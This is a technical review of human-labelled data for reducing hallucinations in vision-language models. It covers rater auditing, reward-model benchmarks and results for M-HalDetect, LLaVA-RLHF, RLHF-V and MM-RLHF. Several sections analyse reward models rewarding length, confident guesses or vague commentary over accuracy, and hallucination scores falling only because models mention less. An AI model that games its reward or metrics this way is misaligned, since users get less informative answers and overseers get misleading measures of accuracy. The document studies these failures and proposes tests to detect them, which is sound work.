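All the coefficients above use only the raters' verdicts. If a specialist rechecked the 90 claims that both raters accepted in the worked example and found 8 false, raw agreement would still be 92% and kappa would still be 0.29.

A method from wildlife counting gives a rough estimate of how many errors both raters missed. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Here each rater "caught" six false claims and two were the same, so the estimated total is

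$$\frac{6 \times 6}{2} = 18.$$

The raters found 10 different false claims between them, which leaves about 8 that neither found. Each rater would have caught only a third of the errors, despite 92% agreement. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on only two claims that both raters found. It also assumes that every rejection was correct and that the raters missed errors independently. The estimate is too high if some rejections were false alarms, and too low if both raters tend to miss the same hard-to-spot errors.

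Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, directly measured missed errors in chatbot answers to medical questions. Their study used only text, so the rates may not carry over to answers about images and video, but the raters similarly had to find uncommon errors in mostly correct prose. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers labelled the answers section by section. Pairs of raters agreed on 85% of their verdicts, yet alpha was only 0.15.

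The researchers then sent 834 sections to adjudicators, most of them because the raters disagreed or because GPT-5 had flagged an error that no rater had reported. Some adjudicators were medical experts, and others were fact-checkers who looked for published evidence. An individual first-pass rater caught 21% of what the experts judged to be errors and 20% of what the fact-checkers judged to be errors. The experts confirmed 87% of the errors that first-pass raters reported, and the fact-checkers confirmed 75%.

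These figures depend on how Cecil and Freedman built the reference labels. Most sections that nobody had questioned counted as correct, so the true catch rate could be lower. On the other hand, adjudicators read comments alleging an error before they finished, and Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a persuasive but incorrect comment could have influenced them. This would make the first-pass raters look worse than they were. Where two experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, with an alpha of 0.05.

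Another dataset has the same problem. Cecil and Freedman examined MedExpert, an earlier set of labelled medical answers, and selected sections where GPT-5 had flagged an error but the original labels implied there was none. Medical experts found an error in 78% of these sections. Some of the errors were arguably outside MedExpert's intended scope, so the figure isn't a fair measure of its raters' accuracy. But at least one, a claim about bleeding after amniocentesis, could have caused harm.

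### Auditing the labels

An audit has to include claims that nobody disputed, because errors that every rater missed are among them.

Known-answer items are claims that specialists have already judged true or false. The project mixes them into the ordinary work so that raters can't recognise them, then calculates accuracy separately for true and false claims. A single overall figure would be misleading, since a rater who accepts every claim is right 94% of the time if 6% of the claims are false. Specialists can also settle easy claims most readily, so a test made only of easy claims will overestimate how well raters do on harder ones.

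A project can directly measure what raters miss by changing one detail in a correct claim, such as the material of a boat, and counting how many raters notice. These planted errors need to resemble the model's real ones. SHEEP's writers had to plant errors that a rater could find from the image alone, which may be one reason raters agreed more on responses with planted errors. Even so, raters sometimes marked nothing in these responses.

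If a model inserts the errors, people have to check them before use. In *Hal-Eval*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 insert hallucinations into image captions and found that about 30% of a random sample didn't meet their standard. After GPT-4 cleaned up the set, more than 97% passed a manual check.

Small tests measure individual raters imprecisely. Someone who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. Planted errors are therefore better for measuring a whole team. The project must also remove the altered responses before training, or at least never use them as chosen responses.

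In blind second labelling, another rater judges a sample without seeing the earlier verdicts, which could influence the new ones. The sample should include randomly drawn accepted claims as well as disputed ones. Suppose a team rejected 200 claims, all correctly, and accepted 10,000. A careful second check of 300 accepted claims finds that 12, or 4%, are false. That suggests about 400 of the accepted claims are false, so the team caught roughly a third of all the errors. The second rater probably missed some too, which would make the true share even smaller.

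Disputed claims then go to an adjudicator, who records a verdict and the evidence for it. For a picture, the evidence is the region that decides the claim and a short reason. The order Cecil and Freedman used for their medical experts is worth copying. The experts judged each section themselves, read the comments about it, and only then revised their verdicts, so an auditor can see how often a comment changed someone's mind. In 12% of the judgements, the experts reported that they needed to do more research. An adjudicator of images needs that option too, along with a way to report that the instructions don't settle the claim. Otherwise a gap in the instructions will be recorded as a rater's mistake.

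Preference pairs also need a check for errors in the chosen response, because a high overall rating doesn't rule them out. Most of the longer medical answers that Cecil and Freedman's raters had given the highest possible accuracy rating contained at least one section with an error.

The auditor draws a random sample of pairs and checks every claim in both responses against the picture. The auditor then reports how often the chosen response contains a false claim and how often it contains more false claims than the rejected one. A false claim in an otherwise better response may need only a one-word correction. If the chosen response is less accurate and the raters' instructions put accuracy first, the project should swap the labels or drop the pair.

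## When labels reward style instead of accuracy

A reward model may learn something other than accuracy even if an audit confirms that the chosen response in every training pair is the more accurate one. Chosen responses can also differ from rejected ones in length, confident tone, tidy formatting or cautious vagueness, and the model can learn these differences from the text without using the image or video.

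### A rule that never sees the picture

Suppose a project has 1,000 correctly labelled preference pairs, and the chosen response is the shorter one in 700 of them. This could easily happen, because a shorter response makes fewer claims and has fewer chances to be wrong. A rule that always picks the shorter response would match 70% of the labels, more than the 65% that LLaVA-RLHF's reward model matched in its own dataset with the images available.

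The pairwise loss encourages a reward model to learn this rule. If the model always scores the shorter response higher by a gap $g$, its average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = -0.7\log\sigma(g) - 0.3\log\sigma(-g).$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(g) = 0.7$, at a gap of about 0.85, where it is 0.611, down from 0.693 at the start of training. Lowering it further requires information that length doesn't provide. That information could come from the image, but it could also come from another feature of the text.

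The rule scores 70% because it is right on all 700 pairs where the shorter response is better and wrong on all 300 where the longer one is. If the project uses this reward model for reinforcement learning, the vision-language model will learn to write shorter answers, even when a longer one would have been correct.

### Confident detail, vague wording and commentary

Two sample answers from LLaVA-RLHF show why style and accuracy are hard to separate. In the first, a photograph shows the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas", and the reference answer infers that the photo was taken at a Houston airport. LLaVA-RLHF names the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and cites a large sign as evidence. Sun and colleagues present this answer as more helpful than earlier models' answers. But Houston has more than one airport, and the slogan doesn't identify which one, so the name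 may be a confident guess.

The second question asks for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but nobody is riding it. An earlier version of the model answered that the rider was a man. LLaVA-RLHF answers that the image doesn't provide enough information, mentions that the motorcycle is parked, then discusses the rider's possible gender. This answer avoids that false claim but never plainly states that there is no rider. A rater might reasonably prefer it to "a man", and a reward model trained on that choice could learn to score long, cautious answers higher.

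Commentary causes a similar problem. The two-class M-HalDetect reward model gave very high scores to subjective analysis. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that such sentences are easier to recognise as free of hallucination than factual descriptions are.

Their scoring method makes this matter more. For each sentence, the reward model estimates the probability $p$ that it contains no hallucination, and the response's score is the average of $-\log p$ over its sentences, so lower is better. A description with two factual sentences, each with $p = 0.7$, scores 0.36. Adding "Overall, the scene captures the charm of daily life" with $p = 0.99$ improves the score to 0.24, although the description is no more accurate.

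Gunjal and colleagues instead chose a model with analysis as a third class. It classified 71.4% of sentences correctly, against 79.2% for the two-class model, but distinguishing three classes is harder. When they merged "accurate" and "analysis" afterwards, the two models performed about equally well, so the extra class didn't make the model worse at finding errors. They report that high scores for analysis were less of a problem with three classes, but not by how much. A third class helps only if the final score treats analysis differently from accurate description. If every sentence that isn't a hallucination still counts as a success, adding analysis can still raise the score.

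Gunjal and colleagues also left analysis out when they measured hallucination. They divided the number of inaccurate words by the number of non-analysis words, so adding analysis can't lower the error rate. Vague description still can, because "some flowers" is harder to get wrong than "three red tulips". After optimising against hallucination, they noticed that some descriptions had become slightly more generic and perhaps less precise.

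### Reward models that barely need the image

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured how much a reward model can learn from the text alone. They built reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, and trained them on three preference datasets. They removed the images either only at test time or during both training and testing.

| | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
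|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preference | GPT-4V compared responses | hallucinations added to a standard answer | people corrected errors |
| Pairs in which the chosen response is longer | 59.8% | 31.5% | 67.8% |
| Accuracy with images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Accuracy when only the test lacks images | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy when training and test both lack images | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

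A reward model that never received an image was, on average, only 1.2 points less accurate than one that did. The RLHF-V result is the most surprising, because people made those corrections, and corrections were supposed to exclude spurious differences. The corrected response in this set is also usually the longer one, which is unexpected because deletions shorten a response.

Length explains only part of the result. Always choosing the longer response in RLHF-V would match about 68% of the labels, well below the text-only model's 85.5%. When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that the chosen response was longer as often as shorter, the text-only models became slightly less accurate but still did well.

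The labels can be correct even when text-only accuracy is high. If a model often invents people in the background, a mention of background people is a fair sign of an error in its responses. But a reward model that relies on this sign will also penalise a correct description of a crowded street.

The hallucinations added in POVID often introduce details irrelevant to the question, and the reward models seem to have learned to treat such details as a sign of a bad response. When Li and colleagues slightly edited both responses in one example, neither the ordinary reward model nor the text-only one scored the correct response higher. This is a single constructed case, but the results across datasets suggest the same thing.

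#### What happens on another dataset

The reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on pairs from their own dataset and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. The model trained on POVID fell from 100% to 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than chance. The amount of training data doesn't seem to be the main reason for the drop. Cutting VLFeedback from about 79,000 instructions to 3,000 lowered its model's average accuracy on the other datasets only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

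To see whether text shortcuts contributed to the drop, Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set into the pairs a text-only reward model judged correctly and the pairs it got wrong. The ordinary reward models were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. Some gap would be likely even without shortcuts, because two models with the same starting weights and training pairs will often misjudge the same pairs.

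Their remedy gives stronger evidence. During training, a text-only copy of the reward model learns alongside the main one, and each pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the text-only copy's loss on the pair and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}$ is the main model's. If the text-only copy has a loss of 1.2 and the main model 0.4, the weight is 0.75. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.3, the weight is 0.25. Pairs that the text alone can't settle therefore count for more, and the project discards the text-only copy after training.

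This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on familiar ones from 91.4% to 90.2%. The data were the same, so the gain suggests that text shortcuts had caused much of the original drop.

Li and colleagues also had InternVL2-8B write 64 responses to each question and used a reward model to pick the best. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, the score without this selection was 43.4. Selecting with the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered it to 39.9, while selecting with the reweighted version raised it to 44.5. On a hallucination test, the ordinary model raised the score from 3.26 to 3.55, and the reweighted one raised it slightly more, to 3.61. GPT-4o graded all these responses, and its grades may also depend on style.

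### Giving the reward model facts about the picture

Fact-RLHF, the method behind LLaVA-RLHF, gives the reward model the captions and explanations described earlier rather than reweighting the preference pairs. The reward model uses this information both when it learns from the pairs and when it scores new responses. Sun and colleagues compared Fact-RLHF with ordinary reinforcement learning, using a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model and a 13-billion-parameter reward model.

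| Training | LLaVA-Bench (general quality) | MMHal-Bench (hallucination, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Fact-RLHF | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Training with the ordinary reward model improved general quality by seven points without improving the hallucination score. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the vision-language model writing longer responses, which the reward model scored higher, instead of reducing hallucinations. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, and it may also have given longer responses higher scores on LLaVA-Bench.

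Fact-RLHF did better on both, but the captions may not explain all of the improvement. The method also penalises wrong answers to questions with a known answer and subtracts a penalty for every token in a response, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these three changes. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive responses can score well on MMHal-Bench, so the length penalty alone might explain some of the gain. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so a difference of 0.3 is fairly uncertain.

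Captions have limits as evidence too. Five short captions of a harbour will probably mention the boats but not what their hulls are made of. A reward model that relies on them could miss a false claim that a boat is wooden, or penalise a true detail that no caption mentions. The method also needs images that already have captions.

### What reward model benchmarks measure

VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench, two common benchmarks for multimodal reward models, consist of response pairs with a known preferred response. VL-RewardBench covers general questions, hallucination and reasoning. The scores here come from two papers that propose new reward models, *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026).

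| Judge or reward model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.3% | 21.8% | 54.6% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.6% | 78.9% | 86.7% | 73.4% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 80.1% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 68.6% |
| MM-RLHF's reward model | 45.0% | 50.5% | 57.6% | 51.0% |
| MSRL, 8 billion parameters | 75.4% | 78.2% | 74.2% | 75.9% |

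Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 21.8% on hallucination, far below the 50% expected by chance, so some feature of the false responses may have led it to choose them. Gemini 3 Pro is strong on hallucination and reasoning but close to chance on general questions, while IXC-2.5-Reward shows the opposite pattern. This may be because the general preferences depend partly on taste, which a reward model can learn from similar preference data. The scores can't confirm this, because a correct choice may come from checking the image or from recognising a style. VisionArena, a collection of human preferences that *Learning What Matters* uses for training, has the same problem, because a preference alone doesn't show whether accuracy or style decided it.

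In *MSRL*, Wang and colleagues trained their reward model first on 400,000 text-only preferences, then on captions and images. Without the text-only stage, the average on VL-RewardBench fell from 75.9% to 68.8%, with a loss of 12.7 points on general questions and 4.8 on hallucination. They conclude that skill at judging text transfers to images, which is plausible. However, the same gain could appear if the benchmark rewards some preferences that are visible in the text. Running the benchmark without its images would help distinguish these explanations.

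#### Why one reward model scores both 85% and 50%

*Learning What Matters* lists MM-RLHF's reward model at 50.15% overall on VL-RewardBench, barely better than chance. Zhang and colleagues, who built the model, report that it scores 85% on their own benchmark, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. Their table also includes the 50.15% figure, so the two papers are consistent.

The difference comes from how the two tests were built. Zhang and colleagues drew the 170 pairs of their benchmark from the MM-RLHF dataset, so it shares its raters, rules and sources of responses with the training data, while VL-RewardBench does not. Li and colleagues found a similar fall when they tested their reward models on another dataset, but nobody has shown that text shortcuts caused the fall on VL-RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues say a rival reward model did poorly on their benchmark because it overfitted to its training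 data, and their own model may have done worse on VL-RewardBench for the same reason.

The way of averaging also makes a small difference. In Zhang and colleagues' table, the average for GPT-4o and most other rivals is the mean of the three categories. Their own model's category mean is 51.01, while *Learning What Matters* gives its overall accuracy as 50.15. GPT-4o leads by 11 points on the category mean and by almost 16 on overall accuracy, where it scores 65.8%. Zhang and colleagues' model trails GPT-4o in all three categories of this benchmark, although they describe it as comparable to GPT-4o or better on both benchmarks.

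The table in *MSRL* lists the same reward model's average on Multimodal RewardBench as 72.2%, including 92.9% on safety and 54.3% on knowledge. Without the safety category, the average would be about 65%. Someone who wants a reward model to reduce hallucination should therefore look at the category scores first.

### Four tests for image use

A project can test its own reward model on held-out preference pairs. The first, third and fourth tests below follow checks by Li and colleagues. The image swap is a suggestion based on how the pairwise loss works.

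| Test | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the image | accuracy barely changes | the text is enough to predict most of these labels |
| | accuracy falls to about 50% | the model needs the image for these pairs |
| Swap the image for one that makes the rejected response true | the preferred response stays the same | the image has too little effect on the choice |
| | the preference reverses | the model uses the visual detail that changed |
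| Match pairs for length | accuracy falls sharply | much of the original accuracy came from length |
| | accuracy holds | length isn't the main cue, but other text cues may remain |
| Plant one wrong word | the model prefers the altered response about half the time | it misses this kind of error, even if its overall score is high |
| | it prefers the original with the image but not without it | it finds the error by using the image |

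A second reward model trained on text alone is a useful comparison for the image-free test. A model trained with images may do worse without them partly because the input is unfamiliar, which would make it look more dependent on the image than it is. In Li and colleagues' experiment, removing images only at test time lowered scores by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 1.2 when they were also left out of training.

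A random replacement image is a poor choice for the swap because both responses will probably be false, so neither should be preferred. Comparing one response's score across two images doesn't help much either, because the pairwise loss doesn't give individual scores a fixed meaning.

The swap works well combined with a planted word. For example, a reward model can score "A blue kettle sits on the stove" and "A red kettle sits on the stove" with a photograph of a blue kettle, then with one of a red kettle. The sentences have the same tone and format, and are almost the same length. A reward model that uses only the text will prefer the same sentence both times, so it will be right once and wrong once. If the project gives credit only when both choices are right, such a model will score zero, while random choices would score 25% on average.

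For the length test, it helps to report accuracy separately for pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where it is shorter. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the rule that always prefers the shorter response would score 0% on the first group and 100% on the second, which shows the problem much more clearly than the 70% average.

All of these tests need enough pairs, because an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way with 100 independent pairs and about 5 with 400. Planted errors should also cover several types, since a reward model that detects an invented dog may still miss a false claim about what a boat is made of.

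A project can use the text-only model even before training its main reward model. If the text-only model predicts 85% of the held-out labels, as it did for RLHF-V, the project can give the easily predicted pairs less weight or collect more pairs that can't be judged without the picture.

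## Whether training on human labels reduces hallucinated image descriptions

Researchers have trained vision-language models on all four human-labelled sets described earlier: M-HalDetect, the LLaVA-RLHF comparisons, RLHF-V and MM-RLHF. The reported drops in hallucination range from zero to 76%, and those for RLHF-V alone are 26%, 35% and 76%. Much of this spread comes from differences in how hallucination was measured, so the measures are explained before the results.

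### How the measures count errors

CHAIR compares the objects mentioned in a description with a list of the objects in the image. CHAIR-i is the share of object mentions that are false, and CHAIR-s is the share of responses that contain at least one false mention. If ten responses contain 50 object mentions, of which six are false and spread over four responses, CHAIR-i is 6/50, or 12%, and CHAIR-s is 4/10, or 40%.

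In this hypothetical example, the model then drops the 15 mentions it is least sure of, of which five are false and ten are true. The images contain 80 objects in total, and no object is mentioned twice.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Object mentions | 50 | 35 |
| False mentions | 6 | 1 |
| Responses with a false mention | 4 | 1 |
| CHAIR-i | 12% | 2.9% |
| CHAIR-s | 40% | 10% |
| Coverage | 44/80 = 55% | 34/80 = 42.5% |

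Both hallucination measures fall by about three quarters, although the model doesn't recognise anything it missed before. Some readers would welcome the change, but its drawback appears only in the coverage figure.

CHAIR-s can fall when descriptions mention fewer objects, even if the remaining mentions are no more reliable. If 5% of mentions are false and errors are independent, a description with ten mentions has a 40% chance of containing an error, while one with five mentions has a 23% chance.

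LRV, a model whose developers limited the length of its responses, is an example of this problem. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, 32.3% of LRV's detailed descriptions named an absent object, against 50.5% for Muffin, the base model for RLHF-V. But 22.3% of LRV's object mentions were false, close to Muffin's 24.5%. When people checked for errors of every kind, they found that 82.9% of LRV's responses contained at least one, the highest rate in the table.

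Five measures appear in most of the experiments below.

| Measure | Material | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench | detailed descriptions of 300 COCO photographs | CHAIR-i and CHAIR-s | ignores colours, counts, positions and missing objects |
| AMBER, descriptive part | descriptions of 1,004 images | CHAIR-i, CHAIR-s and coverage | covers only objects |
| POPE | yes/no questions about whether an object is present, 3,000 of them in the hardest set | accuracy and precision | doesn't test descriptions |
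| MMHal-Bench | 96 questions | a GPT-4 score from 0 to 6, with scores below 3 counted as hallucinations | the judge doesn't see the image |
| Human marking | 50 to 146 responses in these studies | false claims of any kind | small samples |

Object HalBench uses ChatGPT to extract object names from each response, then checks them against COCO's labels. Its response-level rate excludes responses that mention no COCO objects. The setup also varies between studies. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some use only 50 images. A figure from one paper is therefore a poor baseline for another.

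AMBER is the most useful automatic measure here because it scores coverage, but it can still miss a broken response. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, a model got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence on 15.7% of the AMBER images. Its hallucination rate was 15.4%, less than half the original model's 34.7%, so anyone looking only at that rate would have thought the model had improved.

POPE depends on an answer key, and *RePOPE* (2025), which rechecked that key, found errors in it. If the key misses a cup at the edge of a photograph, a model that correctly answers "yes" is marked wrong. Sun and colleagues add that a model's yes/no answers sometimes disagree with its detailed descriptions.

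Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench to measure hallucination with open questions about attributes, counts, spatial relations and other common sources of error. GPT-4 judges each response using a list of the image's contents and a human-written answer. Its verdicts matched human judgements 94% of the time when Sun and colleagues checked them for two models. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 unreliable on the same benchmark because the written notes about each image were incomplete, so they had people judge the responses instead.

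The original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model scores unusually badly on the benchmark because Sun and colleagues kept questions that it had answered with a hallucination. A retrained version would therefore probably improve somewhat even if its general error rate stayed the same.

### M-HalDetect: the same labels, better and worse results

The M-HalDetect experiments are from 2023 and now dated, but people marked the final descriptions by hand. Gunjal and colleagues used 50 photographs from outside the training set and measured the share of words that were wrong, excluding passages of analysis.

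The table includes two ways of using the labels. Chunk-level DPO trains InstructBLIP on the marked spans. Best-of-16 and best-of-64 selection leave the model unchanged and use a reward model to pick one of 16 or 64 responses. Temperature sets how randomly a model picks each token, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one.

| Model and method | Wrong words | Change from that model's baseline |
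|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, untrained baseline, temperature 0 | 29% | |
| Chunk-level DPO, temperature 0 | 17% | 41% lower |
| Chunk-level DPO, temperature 1 | 25% | 14% lower |
| Chunk-level DPO with analysis penalised, temperature 0 | 30% | 3% higher |
| Chunk-level DPO with analysis penalised, temperature 1 | 42% | 45% higher |
| InstructBLIP, best of 16 | 18% | 38% lower |
| InstructBLIP, best of 64 | 13% | 55% lower |
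| LLaVA, best of 16 | 16.6%, from 19.5% | 15% lower |
| mPLUG-Owl, best of 16 | 29.3%, from 52.4% | 44% lower |

The paper's abstract gives a 57% reduction for mPLUG-Owl, another open model, but the figures in its results table work out at 44%.

The 41% and 55% reductions are evidence for different claims, and only the DPO rows concern training. Best-of-64 selection shows that the labels contain usable information about errors, and the gains on LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl suggest that some of this information also applies to other models' text. But selection requires generating 64 responses to deliver one, and it doesn't make the model more accurate.

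The results in those rows depend heavily on whether the "analysis" class is penalised. Penalising it removed the whole benefit, and at temperature 1 produced far more errors than the baseline, even though the human labels were the same. The 14% figure compares sampling at temperature 1 with a baseline at temperature 0, where InstructBLIP should hallucinate least, so a comparison at equal temperature would probably show a larger drop.

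Shorter responses don't automatically score better on this measure, unlike on CHAIR-s, but leaving out uncertain details still improves the score. Gunjal and colleagues did not measure coverage, so it isn't clear how much of the 41% came from leaving out such details.

### LLaVA-RLHF: most of the gain came before the preference labels

LLaVA-RLHF, also from 2023, scored higher on MMHal-Bench than the original LLaVA. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, the smaller version's score rose from 1.3 to 2.1 out of 6, but that rise reflects several changes, not only the training on human labels.

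| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench (general quality) |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA data | 1.3 | 81.0 |
| Plus yes/no questions from VQA-v2 | 2.0 | 30.4 |
| Plus yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and captions | 1.8 | 86.3 |
| Then reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward model | 1.8 | 93.4 |
| Or reinforcement learning with Fact-RLHF | 2.1 | 94.1 |

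Better example answers raised the score by 0.5 before the model had learned from any preference labels. Of the two kinds of reinforcement learning compared earlier, only Fact-RLHF raised it further, by 0.3.

The model in the table's yes/no row almost matched the finished LLaVA-RLHF on hallucination, but its general quality score fell sharply to 30.4. Training on "yes" and "no" probably taught it to give very short answers, which contain few claims that could be false, so a good hallucination score on this benchmark may not mean that a model describes images well.

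In later tests, LLaVA-RLHF did worse than LLaVA-1.5, a successor to LLaVA with better ordinary training. Yang and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter versions on AMBER and found a false object in 46.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's descriptions and 34.7% of LLaVA-1.5's. LLaVA-RLHF started from a different model, although their table lists it beneath LLaVA-1.5 as if it were built on that model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that preference training did harm, but it does suggest that better ordinary training can help more than these preference labels did.

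### RLHF-V: one model, three very different drops

RLHF-V produced the largest reported reduction in hallucination of the four. Yu and colleagues compared it with Muffin on Object HalBench. They also had people mark errors in 146 responses, 50 to description prompts and 96 to MMHal-Bench questions.

| Share of responses or mentions with an error | Muffin | RLHF-V | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
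| Object HalBench, responses | 50.5% | 12.2% | 76% |
| Object HalBench, object mentions | 24.5% | 7.5% | 69% |
| Position errors, marked by people | 16.4% | 7.5% | 54% |
| Number errors, marked by people | 26.0% | 14.4% | 45% |
| Object errors, marked by people | 33.6% | 21.9% | 35% |
| Any error, marked by people | 74.7% | 55.5% | 26% |

The 76% drop covers only false mentions of the common objects on COCO's list, and only in detailed descriptions. People checking for object errors could mark any invented object, and most of the responses they checked were answers to questions. The 26% figure is based on every kind of error, so a response that went from three false claims to one still counted as a failure.

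The paper's abstract reports a 34.8% reduction in "the hallucination rate", which is the human evaluation result for objects. The last row shows how often a response can be trusted in full, and more than half of RLHF-V's responses still contained an error.

The human samples are also small. The 26% drop corresponds to 109 flawed responses before training and 81 after it. If the two sets are treated as independent samples, the rate of flawed responses fell by 19 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. We can therefore be fairly confident that the rate fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

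Another group, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), later tested the published model in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* and found a similar contrast. The share of Object HalBench responses containing hallucinations fell from 53.0% to 8.5%. On MMHal-Bench, with automatic grading, the hallucination rate fell only from 66.7% to 56.2%, a difference of ten questions. These results make a fluke in the original evaluation less likely, but they don't show which part of the training caused the improvement.

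#### What the other training changes contributed

RLHF-V differed from Muffin in more than its human corrections. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a large set of short questions and answers written by people, and stopped cropping training images at random. Cropping can remove an object that the accompanying text still mentions, which trains a model to describe things that aren't in the image. They trained several versions of the model to separate the effects of these changes.

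| Version | Object errors | Number errors | Any error | MMHal-Bench, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6% | 26.0% | 74.7% | 68.8% |
| VQAv2 tuning without the corrections | 34.3% | 17.1% | 65.1% | 58.3% |
| Corrections with ordinary DPO | 21.9% | 11.6% | 57.5% | 54.2% |
| RLHF-V as published | 21.9% | 14.4% | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| RLHF-V with random cropping | 18.5% | 14.4% | 59.6% | 54.2% |

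VQAv2 tuning alone lowered the rate of responses with any error by 9.6 points, half of the total drop of 19.2. It did not reduce object errors, which fell only once the human corrections were added. The corrections therefore probably account for the whole reduction in false objects and about half of the overall reduction.

That even split is uncertain because no version in the table had the corrections without VQAv2 tuning. The two may work better together than apart, or they may fix some of the same mistakes. VQAv2 answers are short, so the tuning may also have reduced errors by making responses shorter.

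The other two comparisons are too close to interpret. The weighted loss, which gives corrected words more influence, beat ordinary DPO by three responses out of 146. Without cropping, the overall figure was better by six responses, but object errors were slightly more common.

The same data and method had a much smaller effect on LLaVA. The number of hallucinations fell by 13.8% and the share of responses with at least one fell by 5.9%, both in relative terms. The corrections were rewrites of Muffin's text, so LLaVA was trained on corrections to another model's mistakes.

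#### Whether the model became less prone to guess from the scene

When given an image of an empty street, a model may describe a person because streets usually have people in them. Yu and colleagues measured this tendency by taking the ten most common objects in each of four types of scene and comparing how often a model hallucinated those objects in that type of scene with how often it did so across all test images.

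In scenes where the absent objects would be expected, the rate of naming them rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points for RLHF-V, 5.0 for GPT-4V and 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5. The RLHF-V paper concludes that its model is more robust to misleading associations. But RLHF-V also names these absent objects much less often in all scenes. Averaged over the four scenes, its rate rose from 3.9% to 5.6% and LLaVA-1.5's rose from 21.8% to 31.0%, which are relative increases of 43% and 42%. RLHF-V seems to have become less likely to name absent objects in general, without becoming less influenced by the scene.

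### What happened to detail and reasoning

Yu and colleagues report mixed helpfulness scores for RLHF-V, although they conclude that it became more trustworthy "without sacrificing" helpfulness. On LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 grades 30 questions of each type, conversation improved from 89.3 to 93.1, but detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and complex reasoning from 97.7 to 91.6. The informativeness score on MMHal-Bench rose from 33.4 to 40.0.

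These tests are small, and tuning on VQAv2 could explain some of the decline. But the two scores that fell were on tasks that need longer answers, where a cautious model would probably score lower.

GPT-4V and RLHF-V had almost the same hallucination rates on Object HalBench. GPT-4V hallucinated objects in 13.6% of responses and 7.3% of object mentions, compared with 12.2% and 7.5% for RLHF-V. But GPT-4V's responses named 2.1 times as many objects on average, so they gave readers considerably more information at about the same error rate per mention. Yu and colleagues attribute this to sharper image input and a stronger language model.

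AMBER gives a direct view of coverage for another model trained on the RLHF-V corrections. Yang and colleagues list the following figures for LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters:

| | LLaVA-1.5-13B | After training on RLHF-V data |
|---|---|---|
| False share of object mentions | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| Responses with a false object | 31.8% | 25.1% |
| Coverage | 51.9% | 46.1% |

The share of mentions that were false hardly changed, while the share of responses containing a false mention fell by a fifth and coverage fell by a ninth. If the model made about 11% fewer mentions and errors occurred independently, the changes in coverage and in the share of false mentions would together lower the share of affected responses from 31.8% to about 27%. Much of the apparent improvement could therefore come from naming fewer things. The smallest differences may not be real, because Yang and colleagues tested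 the original model themselves but took the other results from an earlier paper.

A better test would compare the trained model with the original when the original is told to be brief or to mention only what it is sure of. If both have the same coverage and the trained model makes fewer errors, training has improved accuracy more than a simple instruction could.

### MM-RLHF: small changes on newer models

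In MM-RLHF (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested human labels on newer models by training two versions of LLaVA-OneVision and a small InternVL2 model on their full dataset. Stronger models have since replaced these too.

| Model | CHAIR-i | CHAIR-s | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | POPE accuracy, hardest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2, 1 billion parameters | 8.30 → 7.81 | 38.67 → 37.00 | 55.21 → 55.38 | 86.82 → 86.87 |
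| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 billion | 9.70 → 9.12 | 42.67 → 42.33 | 48.96 → 46.25 | 86.04 → 86.56 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion | 8.52 → 7.69 | 44.00 → 41.67 | 38.54 → 38.54 | 87.08 → 87.68 |

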